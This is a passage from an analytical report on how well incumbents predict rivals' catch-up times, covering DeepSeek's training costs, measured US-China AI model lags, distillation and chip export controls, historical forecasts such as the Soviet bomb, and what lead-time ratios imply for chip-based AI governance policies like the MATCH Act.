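Two weeks before that second visit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the remark look foolish to many people. DeepSeek, which belongs to the founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates V3 as equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 as equal to OpenAI's o1 at reasoning.

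DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the October 2022 export controls, with slower links between chips than the H100 has. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

This is the cost of one successful run, excluding earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and data. DeepSeek also owned its chips. At $30,000 each, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million, and SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company's servers had cost more than $1 billion in total.

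The figure for the run itself is believable. Training takes roughly this many arithmetic operations:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text a model is trained on. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different formula and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported.

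Four methods did most to keep the cost down:

- V3 is a "mixture of experts." It contains many small networks and sends each token to a few of them. If all 671 billion parameters worked on every token, training would take 18 times as much arithmetic.
- While reading a long text, a model stores notes on every earlier token. V3 compresses these notes, so they take up much less memory.
- DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. They are less precise, but the chip can process them about twice as fast.
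- V3 learned to predict more than one token ahead, which improved its test scores.

DeepSeek's engineers also wrote software that moved data between chips while the chips were calculating, to make up for the H800's slow links.

DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, a program checked the answers, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. DeepSeek later said this extra training cost $294,000.

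News reports compared V3's $5.6 million with the $50 million to $100 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost. But GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier, and better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model like GPT-4 would have cost $7 million to $15 million by the time V3 appeared, so V3 was cheaper, but by much less than the comparison suggests.

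DeepSeek therefore does not refute Altman's answer to Anandan's question, because it had well over a hundred staff and far more than $10 million. A team with $10 million could have rented the chips for V3's final run, but only if it already knew what DeepSeek had spent years learning. DeepSeek does refute the broader claim that many people heard, that nobody could compete with OpenAI. Altman gave no date, so neither claim has a lead-time ratio.

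### How far behind Chinese models are

Other Americans made claims about China itself. In May 2024, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt put the American lead in AI at two or three years. By November he was saying that China had largely caught up in six months. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, put the lag at three to six months. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) mentions an earlier lag of "up to five years" but doesn't date it.

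Epoch AI has measured the lag since 2023. It combines many tests into one score, finds the best Chinese model on a given day, and looks up how long ago the best American model reached the same score. The lag averaged seven months through the end of 2025. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Schmidt made his estimate that month, and it was about twice the measured peak.

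CAISI, the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, uses a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and estimates each one's ability and each task's difficulty together, so that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

In spring 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with models that were two months old. The choice of tests explains the difference. On three mathematics contests, V4 scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100, leaving hardly any room for a gap. On a private test of translating programs between computer languages, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can tune a model, deliberately or not, to well-known public tests but not to tests the developer has never seen.

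CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it has some interest in finding a long lag. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and Britain's AI Security Institute has found a similar lag in hacking skills. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons largely overlap.

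| Period | Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Most of 2025 | AI Security Institute | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| First half of 2026 | AI Security Institute | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
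| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |

The lag seems to have shrunk in 2026, though the last row is not directly comparable with the first. Then on July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American AI leaders and policymakers had until then taken comfort in a lag of six to 12 months.

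A week later the British and American testing centers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These were a few tests in one field, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but the results show how much the lag depends on the task.

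K3 also fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### American answers and American chips

Chinese models owe some of their progress to distillation from American ones, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is legal and common, and DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their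 models' answers to train competitors.

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

Some recent evidence supports the official. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, missed its November date for its next big model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blames the new safeguards for the delay. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) says Moonshot has reportedly switched to distilling those companies' models, which it probably wouldn't do if distillation were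 useless to it. However, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 the same week and credits that model's improvement to a new design.

Distillation also limits how far a follower can get, much as copying IBM limited Soviet computer makers, because the stronger model has to exist first. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

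Chinese developers also depend on American chips, some smuggled and many rented abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to ship American chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese customers more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. That many chips could still train V3 in about five months, but newer models need far more. People familiar with Moonshot's plans say that losing all its foreign computing power could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to a year or more.

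Developers can train large models on Chinese chips. In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. But Pangu was not among China's leading models, and no developer of a leading model is confirmed to have trained it entirely on Chinese chips. The short lag of Chinese models is therefore poor evidence that Chinese chips are good. For the same reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from America.

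### Why a large chip gap gives a small model gap

Even without that help, a developer with far fewer chips need not be many years behind. Training runs by leading developers have grown about fourfold a year, and better methods make each operation count for about three times as much as a year earlier. Together these multiply the effective computing power behind the best models by about 12 a year. If a follower knows the same methods but has less computing power, then:

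lag in years = ln(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ ln(12)

With a fifth of the leader's computing power, the follower is about eight months behind. With one twenty-sixth, which is Huawei's 2026 output relative to Nvidia's, it is only about 16 months behind. The lag grows slowly because the leader's training runs were much smaller a year or two ago.

Epoch AI estimates that most leading Chinese models of 2025 used 3 to 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and that GPT-5 used about 15 times as many. The formula converts that ratio into a lag of 13 months, longer than the eight months CAISI measured. Distillation may account for some of the difference, but the formula can't show how much because the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and the growth rates are rough.

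All these measurements cover released models. A company can use a new model internally for months before selling access, or never release it at all. If American companies held their models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, a measured lag of six months would mean a real lag of nine. Outsiders don't know how long the delays are. American companies have more reason to wait, since they can use a strong unreleased model for their own research and have more chips to run it on.

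The gap in total usage is also much closer to the gap in chips. A developer trains a model once, but every answer to a user takes additional computing power. With equally efficient models, a country with one-tenth of the chips can produce only one-tenth of the answers. Cheaper models help a little. On seven tests, CAISI found that V4 cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more to run than the most comparable American model. Even the largest saving would only about double the work a customer could get for the same money.

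## What the record shows when it is measured

The cases so far contain 34 claims about what a rival could achieve, made by incumbents or by people who worked for or advised them. In the table below, a claim failed if the rival reached the milestone before the earliest date the speaker gave, and held if the rival reached it later or never. Times are in years from the date of the claim. The table omits repeated claims, statements too hedged to score, and forecasts by outsiders such as UBS and Epoch AI. Gas centrifuges have no row because officials in that case mostly warned that rivals would succeed.

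| Date | Speaker | Claim | Milestone | Predicted | Actual | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | DuPont's president | Soviet plant like Hanford | Working product | 4–5 | 3.3 | 0.8–0.7 | Failed |
| Oct. 1945 | Groves | Soviet bomb | Demonstration | 5–20 | 3.9 | 0.8–0.2 | Failed |
| Oct. 1945 | Szilard | Soviet bomb | Demonstration | 6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | Failed |
| Nov. 1945 | Groves | Bomb built in secrecy | Demonstration | 15–20 | 3.8 | 0.25–0.19 | Failed |
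| Dec. 1945 | Vandenberg | Soviet bomb | Demonstration | 2 | 3.7 | 1.9 | Held |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | Soviet bomb | Demonstration | 5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | Failed |
| Oct. 1946 | CIA | Soviet bomb | Demonstration | 3–7 | 2.8 | 0.9–0.4 | Failed |
| April 1948 | Oppenheimer | No Soviet bomb "for a long time" | Demonstration | No date | 1.4 | None | Failed |
| May 1948 | Compton | Soviet bomb | Demonstration | At least 4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | Failed |
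| June 1948 | Groves | No Soviet bomb before 1955 | Demonstration | 7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Failed |
| July 1948 | British intelligence | Soviet bomb | Demonstration | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.45 | Failed |
| Sept. 1948 | CIA | Soviet bomb | Demonstration | 1.8–4.8 | 0.9 | 0.5–0.2 | Failed |
| By 1949 | President Truman | Soviets will "never" match the bomb | Demonstration | Never | 1949 | None | Failed |
| 1973 | CIA | Soviet computers will stay inferior | Parity | No date | Not by 1991 | None | Held |
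| 1985 | CIA | Soviet computer lag will grow until 1990 | Parity | 5 | More than 6 | Above 1 | Held |
| 1995 | Goodman and colleagues | Restricted countries cannot match Western multiprocessors | Parity | No date | 21 | None | Depends on meaning |
| 1983 | Mitsubishi Research Institute (reported) | Samsung cannot succeed in memory | Parity | No date | 9 | None | Failed |
| April 2012 | Bohr, Intel | Foundry model is collapsing | Parity | No date | 6 | None | Failed |
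| 1997 | US naval intelligence | Chinese stealth fighter in service | Working product | 18 | About 20 | 1.1 | Held |
| June 2009 | Gates | "A few hundred" by 2025 | Volume | 16 | 16 | About 1 | Held |
| July 2009 | Gates | None by 2020 | Working product | 10.5 | About 8 | 0.7–0.8 | Failed |
| July 2009 | Gates | "A handful" by 2025 | Volume | 15.5 | About 8 | 0.5 | Failed |
| May 2010 | Ulman, US air intelligence | In service around 2018 | Working product | 8 | About 7 | 0.8–0.9 | Failed |
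| Feb. 2011 | Gates | Perhaps 50 by 2020 | Volume | 9 | 9 | About 1 | Held |
| Feb. 2011 | Gates | A couple of hundred by 2025 | Volume | 14 | 12–13 | 0.85–0.95 | Failed |
| 2013 | Bowles, Arianespace | Reusable rockets are "a dream" | Working product | No date | 4 | None | Failed |
| 2013 | Bowles, Arianespace | A $15 million launch is a dream | Price | No date | Not yet | None | Open |
| Sept. 2013 | Musk, SpaceX | No Blue Origin vehicle to take astronauts to the station within 5 years | Working product | 5 | More than 13 | At least 2.6 | Held |
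| 2021 | Wennink, ASML | China makes all its own chip tools | Parity | 15 | Not yet | None yet | Open |
| Dec. 2024 | Fouquet, ASML | China will lag by 10 to 15 years | Parity | No date | Not yet | None | Open |
| April 2025 | Fouquet, ASML | "Many, many years" to Chinese EUV | Working product | No date | Not yet | None | Open |
| Sept. 2026 | Rohmund, Zeiss | Chinese EUV machine | Working product | 15 | Not yet | None yet | Open |
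| June 2025 | Kessler | At most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 | Volume | 200,000 chips | About 800,000 | None | Failed |
| June 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | "Totally hopeless" to compete | Parity | No date | 1.6 | None | Depends on meaning |

Houghton is the source for Truman's "never." Oppenheimer had to explain his own forecast at his 1954 security hearing, where he said, "This was a bad guess," according to Gordin.

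### Why 20 failures out of 27 is not a failure rate

| | Failed | Held | Open | Depends on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Milestone** | | | | |
| First demonstration | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First working product | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Volume production | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Price | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Speaker** | | | | |
| Political and military leaders | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Intelligence agencies | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
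| Scientists and academics | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Companies and their institutes | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Twenty of the 27 settled claims failed. This does not measure how often such claims fail in general, because most of these cases are well known because someone was wrong. The claims are also not independent, since 12 of the 20 failures concern the same event, the Soviet bomb. If we count only the incumbent's best-known claim about each rival, six failed (the Soviet bomb, Samsung, TSMC, the J-20, SpaceX and Huawei's chip output) and two held (Soviet computers and Blue Origin).

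The scoring rule is also strict, because someone whose best guesses are unbiased will still name too late a date about half the time. In the 14 failed claims where the predicted and actual times can be compared, the rival typically took about two-thirds of the shortest time the speaker had allowed. Five of those claims were off by about a fifth or less.

Smith's sample is less biased because he chose Soviet weapons that he considered important to forecast, regardless of how good the forecasts were. The forecasts erred in both directions. In October 1954 a National Intelligence Estimate expected a Soviet intercontinental missile around 1963, or 1960 at the earliest. The missile arrived in 1960, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was about 0.7 using the main date. Jet bombers and missile defenses arrived late, with ratios of 2 or more. Elsewhere Smith concedes a worse miss. In March 1953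 analysts thought the Soviets could test a hydrogen bomb by mid-1955, but the test took place in August 1953, for a ratio of 0.2. Smith still believed that the estimates had given some advance warning of every important Soviet weapon over 15 or 20 years, though by his account analysts generally did not know when the weapons would arrive.

### Three studies of nuclear forecasts

Researchers have checked American nuclear intelligence more systematically and reached results that seem to conflict.

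Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent of the testable assessments were correct. Miller counted an assessment as correct if it gave an event better than even odds and the event happened within the forecast period, usually ten years, or if it gave less than even odds and the event did not happen. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* reports 199 testable assessments and another 54 that were too vague to score because they used words such as "could" or "might".

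Accuracy rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960. Miller attributes this to learning from early mistakes, and the appendix examines other explanations. New spy satellites are an unlikely cause, because they concentrated on countries such as China and India, while the estimates improved most for American allies in Europe and for Japan. The last big improvement, from 56 percent in 1958 to 92 percent in 1960, also did not coincide with a change of staff. Eight of the 13 people who supervised the estimates in 1957 were still there in both of those years.

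Bollfrass, in Good Authority, reports an even better record. He compared how American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. By his calculations, the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while the German estimates were wrong half the time. When analysts were wrong, they usually thought a program was less advanced than it was. Since the 1960s, such underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

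Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount found the opposite in a 2014 study. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons and concludes that the United States overestimated their progress much more often than it underestimated it or got it right. Koch's *Weapons grade* gives the count as nine overestimates among 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

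### Why the studies disagree

Miller counts individual assessments, and 40 of his 199 concern West Germany and Japan, neither of which built a bomb. Montgomery and Mount instead give one verdict per country, and include only countries that probably tried to build a bomb. Ten correct statements that Switzerland would stay non-nuclear would therefore raise a score like Miller's but not affect theirs.

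Repeated estimates can also make analysts seem better at predicting a breakthrough than they are. If a country takes ten years to build a bomb, and an analyst says each year that it will not have one by the end of the year, the analyst is right 90 percent of the time but still fails to predict the bomb.

Intentions are a different subject from capability. Japan could have built a bomb and chose not to, so a forecast that it would go nuclear was wrong even if it judged Japanese engineering correctly. Many early errors were of this kind, as the numbers in Miller's appendix show when they are separated by type:

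| Period | Correct | Expected nuclear weapons efforts that did not follow | Did not expect efforts that did follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1958 | 21 | 18 | 4 |
| 1960–1966 | 135 | 8 | 13 |

In the 1950s the analysts mostly expected too much. In the 1960s they made fewer mistakes, and more of these were underestimates. That agrees with the direction of Bollfrass's finding, though a ratio of 13 to 8 is far below ten to one. Flat denials were usually right in Miller's data. Of the 36 events that analysts gave no chance, three happened.

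The verdict on a single country can also change with new evidence. Koch's 2010 article reports Montgomery's doubts about American warnings that North Korea was enriching uranium with centrifuges. North Korea revealed its centrifuge plant that November, which makes the earlier warnings look less exaggerated, though it doesn't prove they were accurate. With only 16 countries, a few such changes would noticeably affect the overall result.

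Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) surveyed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the other evidence if forecasters tend to overestimate how many countries will try to build a bomb but underestimate how much progress a determined country has already made. For example, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, the United States discovered Israel's reactor complex at Dimona only in late 1960, more than five years after Israel had secretly committed itself to a nuclear program. Claims that a rival cannot achieve a capability are usually about a rival that is already trying, so the underestimates Bollfrass found are the more relevant warning.

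### Confidence among security officials

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners, who were studying at four defense colleges. Each person estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 estimates. One question was whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Most questions were about present facts, but some were about the future.

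Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

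The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 0.25, while someone who answers "90 percent" for statements that are true 57 percent of the time scores 0.35. The average official scored 0.28, and most would have done better by answering "50 percent" to everything. The officials did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

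Friedman also asked different officials opposite versions of the same question. For example, some estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. People apparently find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. If the same bias applies to technology, officials who are asked whether their country will keep its lead will rate that as more likely than officials who are asked whether the rival will catch up.

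The officials answered quickly, without colleagues or research, so the survey measures their intuition rather than finished analysis. Careful analysts may do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, which were, if anything, too cautious. Officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence also did better, scoring 0.274 against 0.291 for the others.

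### How long imitation takes

Economists have measured how quickly companies copy each other, which gives a starting point that doesn't depend on opinions about a particular rival. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) covers 46 major new products. On average, competitors entered the market almost 33 years after the first company around 1900, but only 3.4 years after it for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between companies.

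Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner asked companies in 1981 about 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, and Mansfield summarizes the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. On average, imitators took 70 percent as long as the innovator and spent 65 percent as much. Times varied widely, and for about half the products the imitator took either less than 40 percent as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. Patents gave limited protection, since competitors copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years.

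For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield often attributes this to know-how that the innovator had gained from experience and that patents do not disclose. The data are weaker evidence about incumbents' claims because nobody had yet copied 14 of the 48 products, and for those the study relied on the innovators' own estimates of what imitation would take.

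These are mostly ordinary products, and copying them was legal. Scherer notes that imitating something as complex as an airliner may take a company as much time and money as the original developer spent. The atomic bomb supports this, since by Gordin's account no country has built one faster than the Manhattan Project did.

For complex technology, then, the leader's own development time may be a better first guess than 70 percent of it. It would have worked well for the Soviet bomb. The Americans had needed three and a half years, and adding that to August 1945 gives early 1949. Steury quotes CIA analysts who made a similar calculation in June 1947 and concluded that the Soviets could have a bomb by January 1950 if they had a pilot reactor and kept pace with the American project from then on. The analysts treated this as the worst case and preferred a date of 1953 because they believed the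 Soviets lacked ore, but the worst case was much closer, only four months late. For the J-20, adding the F-22's 24 years to a start in 1997 gives 2021, about four years too late.

The AI Futures Project assumed that China would need the same 23 years for EUV as the rest of the industry, starting in 2015 or 2021, which gives a date between 2038 and 2044. If China instead took 70 percent as long, Mansfield's average, it would need 16 years, and the range would be 2031–2037. China cannot buy parts or hire help as freely as Mansfield's companies could, which favors the longer estimate.

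Entering a market is also much easier than catching up with the pioneer. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* covers 34 kinds of frequently purchased consumer goods and finds that the second company to enter needed more than two decades to eliminate the pioneer's advantage in market share. Even adopting a technology can take longer than that. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer ones spread faster. But that average covers 166 countries, many of them poor, so it is weak evidence of how long a rich rival would take if it were trying to move quickly.

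### The German bomb and the missile gap

Incumbents sometimes overestimate a rival. The United States began its atomic project largely because it feared Germany would get the bomb first, but German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. As late as 2005, Steury still exaggerated Germany's progress, describing the physicist Werner Heisenberg as on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

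In the late 1950s, American intelligence greatly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have by about 1961 (the supposed "missile gap"). Smith explains that the analysts had almost no hard information beyond a successful Soviet test in 1957. They relied mainly on American missile experts, who judged how many missiles a country could manufacture in a given time after such a test. The Soviets built only a handful of that first model. Later in the 1960s, analysts greatly underestimated the Soviet missile force, a criticism Smith accepts.

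Analysts in the 1940s and the late 1950s misjudged Soviet effort more than Soviet engineering. The earlier analysts doubted that the Soviets could achieve goals they were determined to reach, and the later ones assumed that the Soviets would do everything within their ability.

### What separates the failures from the rest

| Rival | Claim | Could outsiders see its progress? | Help from outside | Way around the obstacle |
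|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Failed | Hardly | Spies, German specialists, ore from occupied countries | Graphite reactor |
| Samsung | Failed | Yes | Licensed designs, foreign machines, engineers trained in America | None needed |
| TSMC | Failed | Yes | The same machines as Intel, customers' orders | Shared design rules |
| J-20 | Failed | Partly | Russian engines | Entered service with weaker engines |
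| SpaceX | Failed | Yes | None from Arianespace | None needed |
| Huawei's AI chips | Failed on volume | Hardly | TSMC processor dies, Korean memory | DUV machines; later, slower memory |
| Soviet computers | Held | Yes | IBM designs, some Western equipment | None that worked |
| Blue Origin | Held | Partly | None from SpaceX | None |

Eight rivals are too few for statistics, but they are enough to rule out some simple explanations.

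**Alternative routes.** Four of the six rivals that beat a claim did so partly by avoiding the obstacle the incumbent had in mind. Houghton calls Groves's mistake "mirror-imaging," the assumption that the Soviets would do everything the American way. An official at DuPont, picturing an American plant, told Groves that even with exact blueprints, the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things." Centrifuges are the clearest case of a different route, though nobody in that case made a claim that could be scored. Alternative routes are the most useful of the features because an incumbent can look for them in advance.

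Five of the six also had outside help or could buy what they lacked, but the same was true of some rivals that failed. The type of help seems to matter. Koch quotes Montgomery comparing secretly traded nuclear parts to a used-car salesman's wares, and Libya bought such parts for years and still failed. Help from experienced people has a better record. Iraq's centrifuge program struggled until German engineers arrived, and former ASML engineers were essential to China's EUV prototype. Bollfrass found that analysts judge programs with many imports less accurately, even though imports should be easier to track.

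Secrecy helps explain why governments misjudged the Soviet bomb and Huawei's output. It can't explain why competitors misjudged Samsung, TSMC and SpaceX, which worked largely in the open. Those competitors were wrong about whether the effort would be profitable, or whether anyone would keep funding it through years of losses. Good information still seems to help, since the CIA could examine Soviet computers and its forecasts about them proved correct.

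Groves's argument rested largely on tacit process knowledge, and he was wrong about a rival's first bomb. Such know-how protects a lead better when the rival has to match quality and volume while the leader keeps improving. Soviet computers never caught up, and China needed more than 30 years to put a domestic engine in its best fighter. But Samsung and TSMC, which could buy the leading machines, reached parity.

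Five of the 20 failed claims had no date, but this doesn't show that vague claims fail more often, because a claim that something will never happen can't be proved right. Precise claims can also fail. Gates in July 2009 and Musk in 2013 both named a milestone and a date, and only Musk's claim held. Vagueness mainly makes errors harder to see, which is why Altman and his critics can still disagree about what he said.

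**The speaker's interests.** Bowles and Musk each had a commercial reason to belittle a competitor in 2013, but only one of them was wrong. The CIA had no obvious stake in predicting a late Soviet bomb, yet its estimate was almost as far off as Groves's. The influence of interests is easier to detect across many estimates than in a single claim. Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* compared secret American reports on the size of the Soviet nuclear arsenal with what became known after the Cold War. More hawkish presidents received higher estimates relative to the truth, especially in long-range forecasts. Latham measured how hawkish each president was from speeches the president made before gaining access to secret reports, so the reports cannot have shaped the speeches. He argues that presidents think better of analysts who confirm what they already believe, so analysts who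 want to keep their jobs adjust their estimates. Montgomery likewise found that estimates of North Korea's program followed American policy toward the country. In both studies, the bias came from the policymakers who received the estimates, and it made the rival look stronger.

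## What this means for governing AI through chips

A government that bases an AI policy on a chip chokepoint relies on the claim that rivals cannot make the chips themselves, usually without saying how long that will hold. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described how governments could use control over chips to find out who can train large models, steer computing power toward uses they favor, and enforce rules against dangerous development. All three are easier while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. More recent proposals differ in how long that concentration must last for them to work.

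### How long each policy needs

Bans on selling finished chips need the least time to work. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) describes one such bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for 18 months. Bans on chipmaking tools work more slowly, because a factory keeps the machines it already has. As introduced, the main bill of this kind, the MATCH Act, would have expired after five years.

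Monitoring large groups of chips depends on a manufacturing chokepoint for as long as the rules apply. Inspectors can start from manufacturers' sales records and ask where each chip went, but those records don't cover chips from a manufacturer the inspectors don't know about.

Safeguards built into chips need time to spread. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a bill that would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, to show whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism could be a location check that measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal, or an audit at the buyer's site. Suppose writing the rule takes one year, putting the mechanism into production takes another, and older chips stay useful for five more. It would then take seven years for most chips in use to have the mechanism. A second supplier could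 undermine the safeguard at any point by selling chips without it.

An international agreement would probably have to last the longest. The 2025 proposal to put every set of chips above 16 H100s into monitored facilities is meant to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, so it would have to stay in force until its members thought the technology was safe to build. Nobody knows when that would be, and fifteen years is only a round number for planning.

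### A planning example

Suppose an incumbent says in December 2026 that a rival needs ten years to make advanced chips in volume. The table shows how long the chokepoint lasts at three lead-time ratios, and whether that is long enough for policies that need three, seven or fifteen years.

| Lead-time ratio | Chokepoint lasts | Three-year policy | Seven-year policy | Fifteen-year policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
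| 0.2 | 2 years, to late 2028 | 1 year short | 5 years short | 13 years short |
| 0.7 | 7 years, to late 2033 | 4 years to spare | Just long enough | 8 years short |
| 1 or more | At least 10 years, to late 2036 | At least 7 years to spare | At least 3 years to spare | Long enough only if the ratio is 1.5 or more |

The CIA's main forecast of the Soviet bomb had a ratio of 0.2, and 0.7 is typical of the failed claims that had dates. These ratios are illustrations rather than a fitted distribution, so they don't show how likely each row is.

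A planner can also work backward from the policy:

length of claim needed = years the policy needs ÷ lead-time ratio

If rivals take 0.7 times as long as incumbents claim, a seven-year policy needs a claim of ten years, and a fifteen-year policy needs a claim of more than 21 years. No one at ASML or Zeiss has estimated that China will need more than 15 years. A fifteen-year agreement therefore has no margin for error even if the longest estimate is exactly right.

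The time is also counted from the date of the claim, not from the start of the policy. If governments then took three years to negotiate an agreement, a chokepoint that lasted seven years would protect the agreement for only four.

### The MATCH Act

Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to do business in China that American law forbids their American competitors from doing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, still service machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips. American controls also apply mostly to named companies and factories. Senator Pete Ricketts complains that Beijing uses front companies to get around the controls, in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

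The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act is meant to close both gaps. The text introduced in April 2026, U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), would work like this:

- Within 60 days, American agencies list the chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" do not make in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The list must include all immersion DUV machines and the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory.
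- Allies that make such equipment have 150 days to ban its sale to those countries. The agencies can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
- If an ally does not act, the United States applies its own ban to that ally's exports, on the grounds that the machines depend on American technology.
- The ban covers servicing, including remote repairs, software updates and training, at Chinese factories that make advanced chips and at any site belonging to SMIC, Huawei or a Chinese toolmaker.
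- Factories in China that foreign companies already own are exempt.

The test for the list is sensible because it is based on volume and parity, so a single Chinese prototype would not remove a tool from the list. But the test applies to what China was making on the day the Act became law, so large-scale Chinese production a few years later would not remove the tool either.

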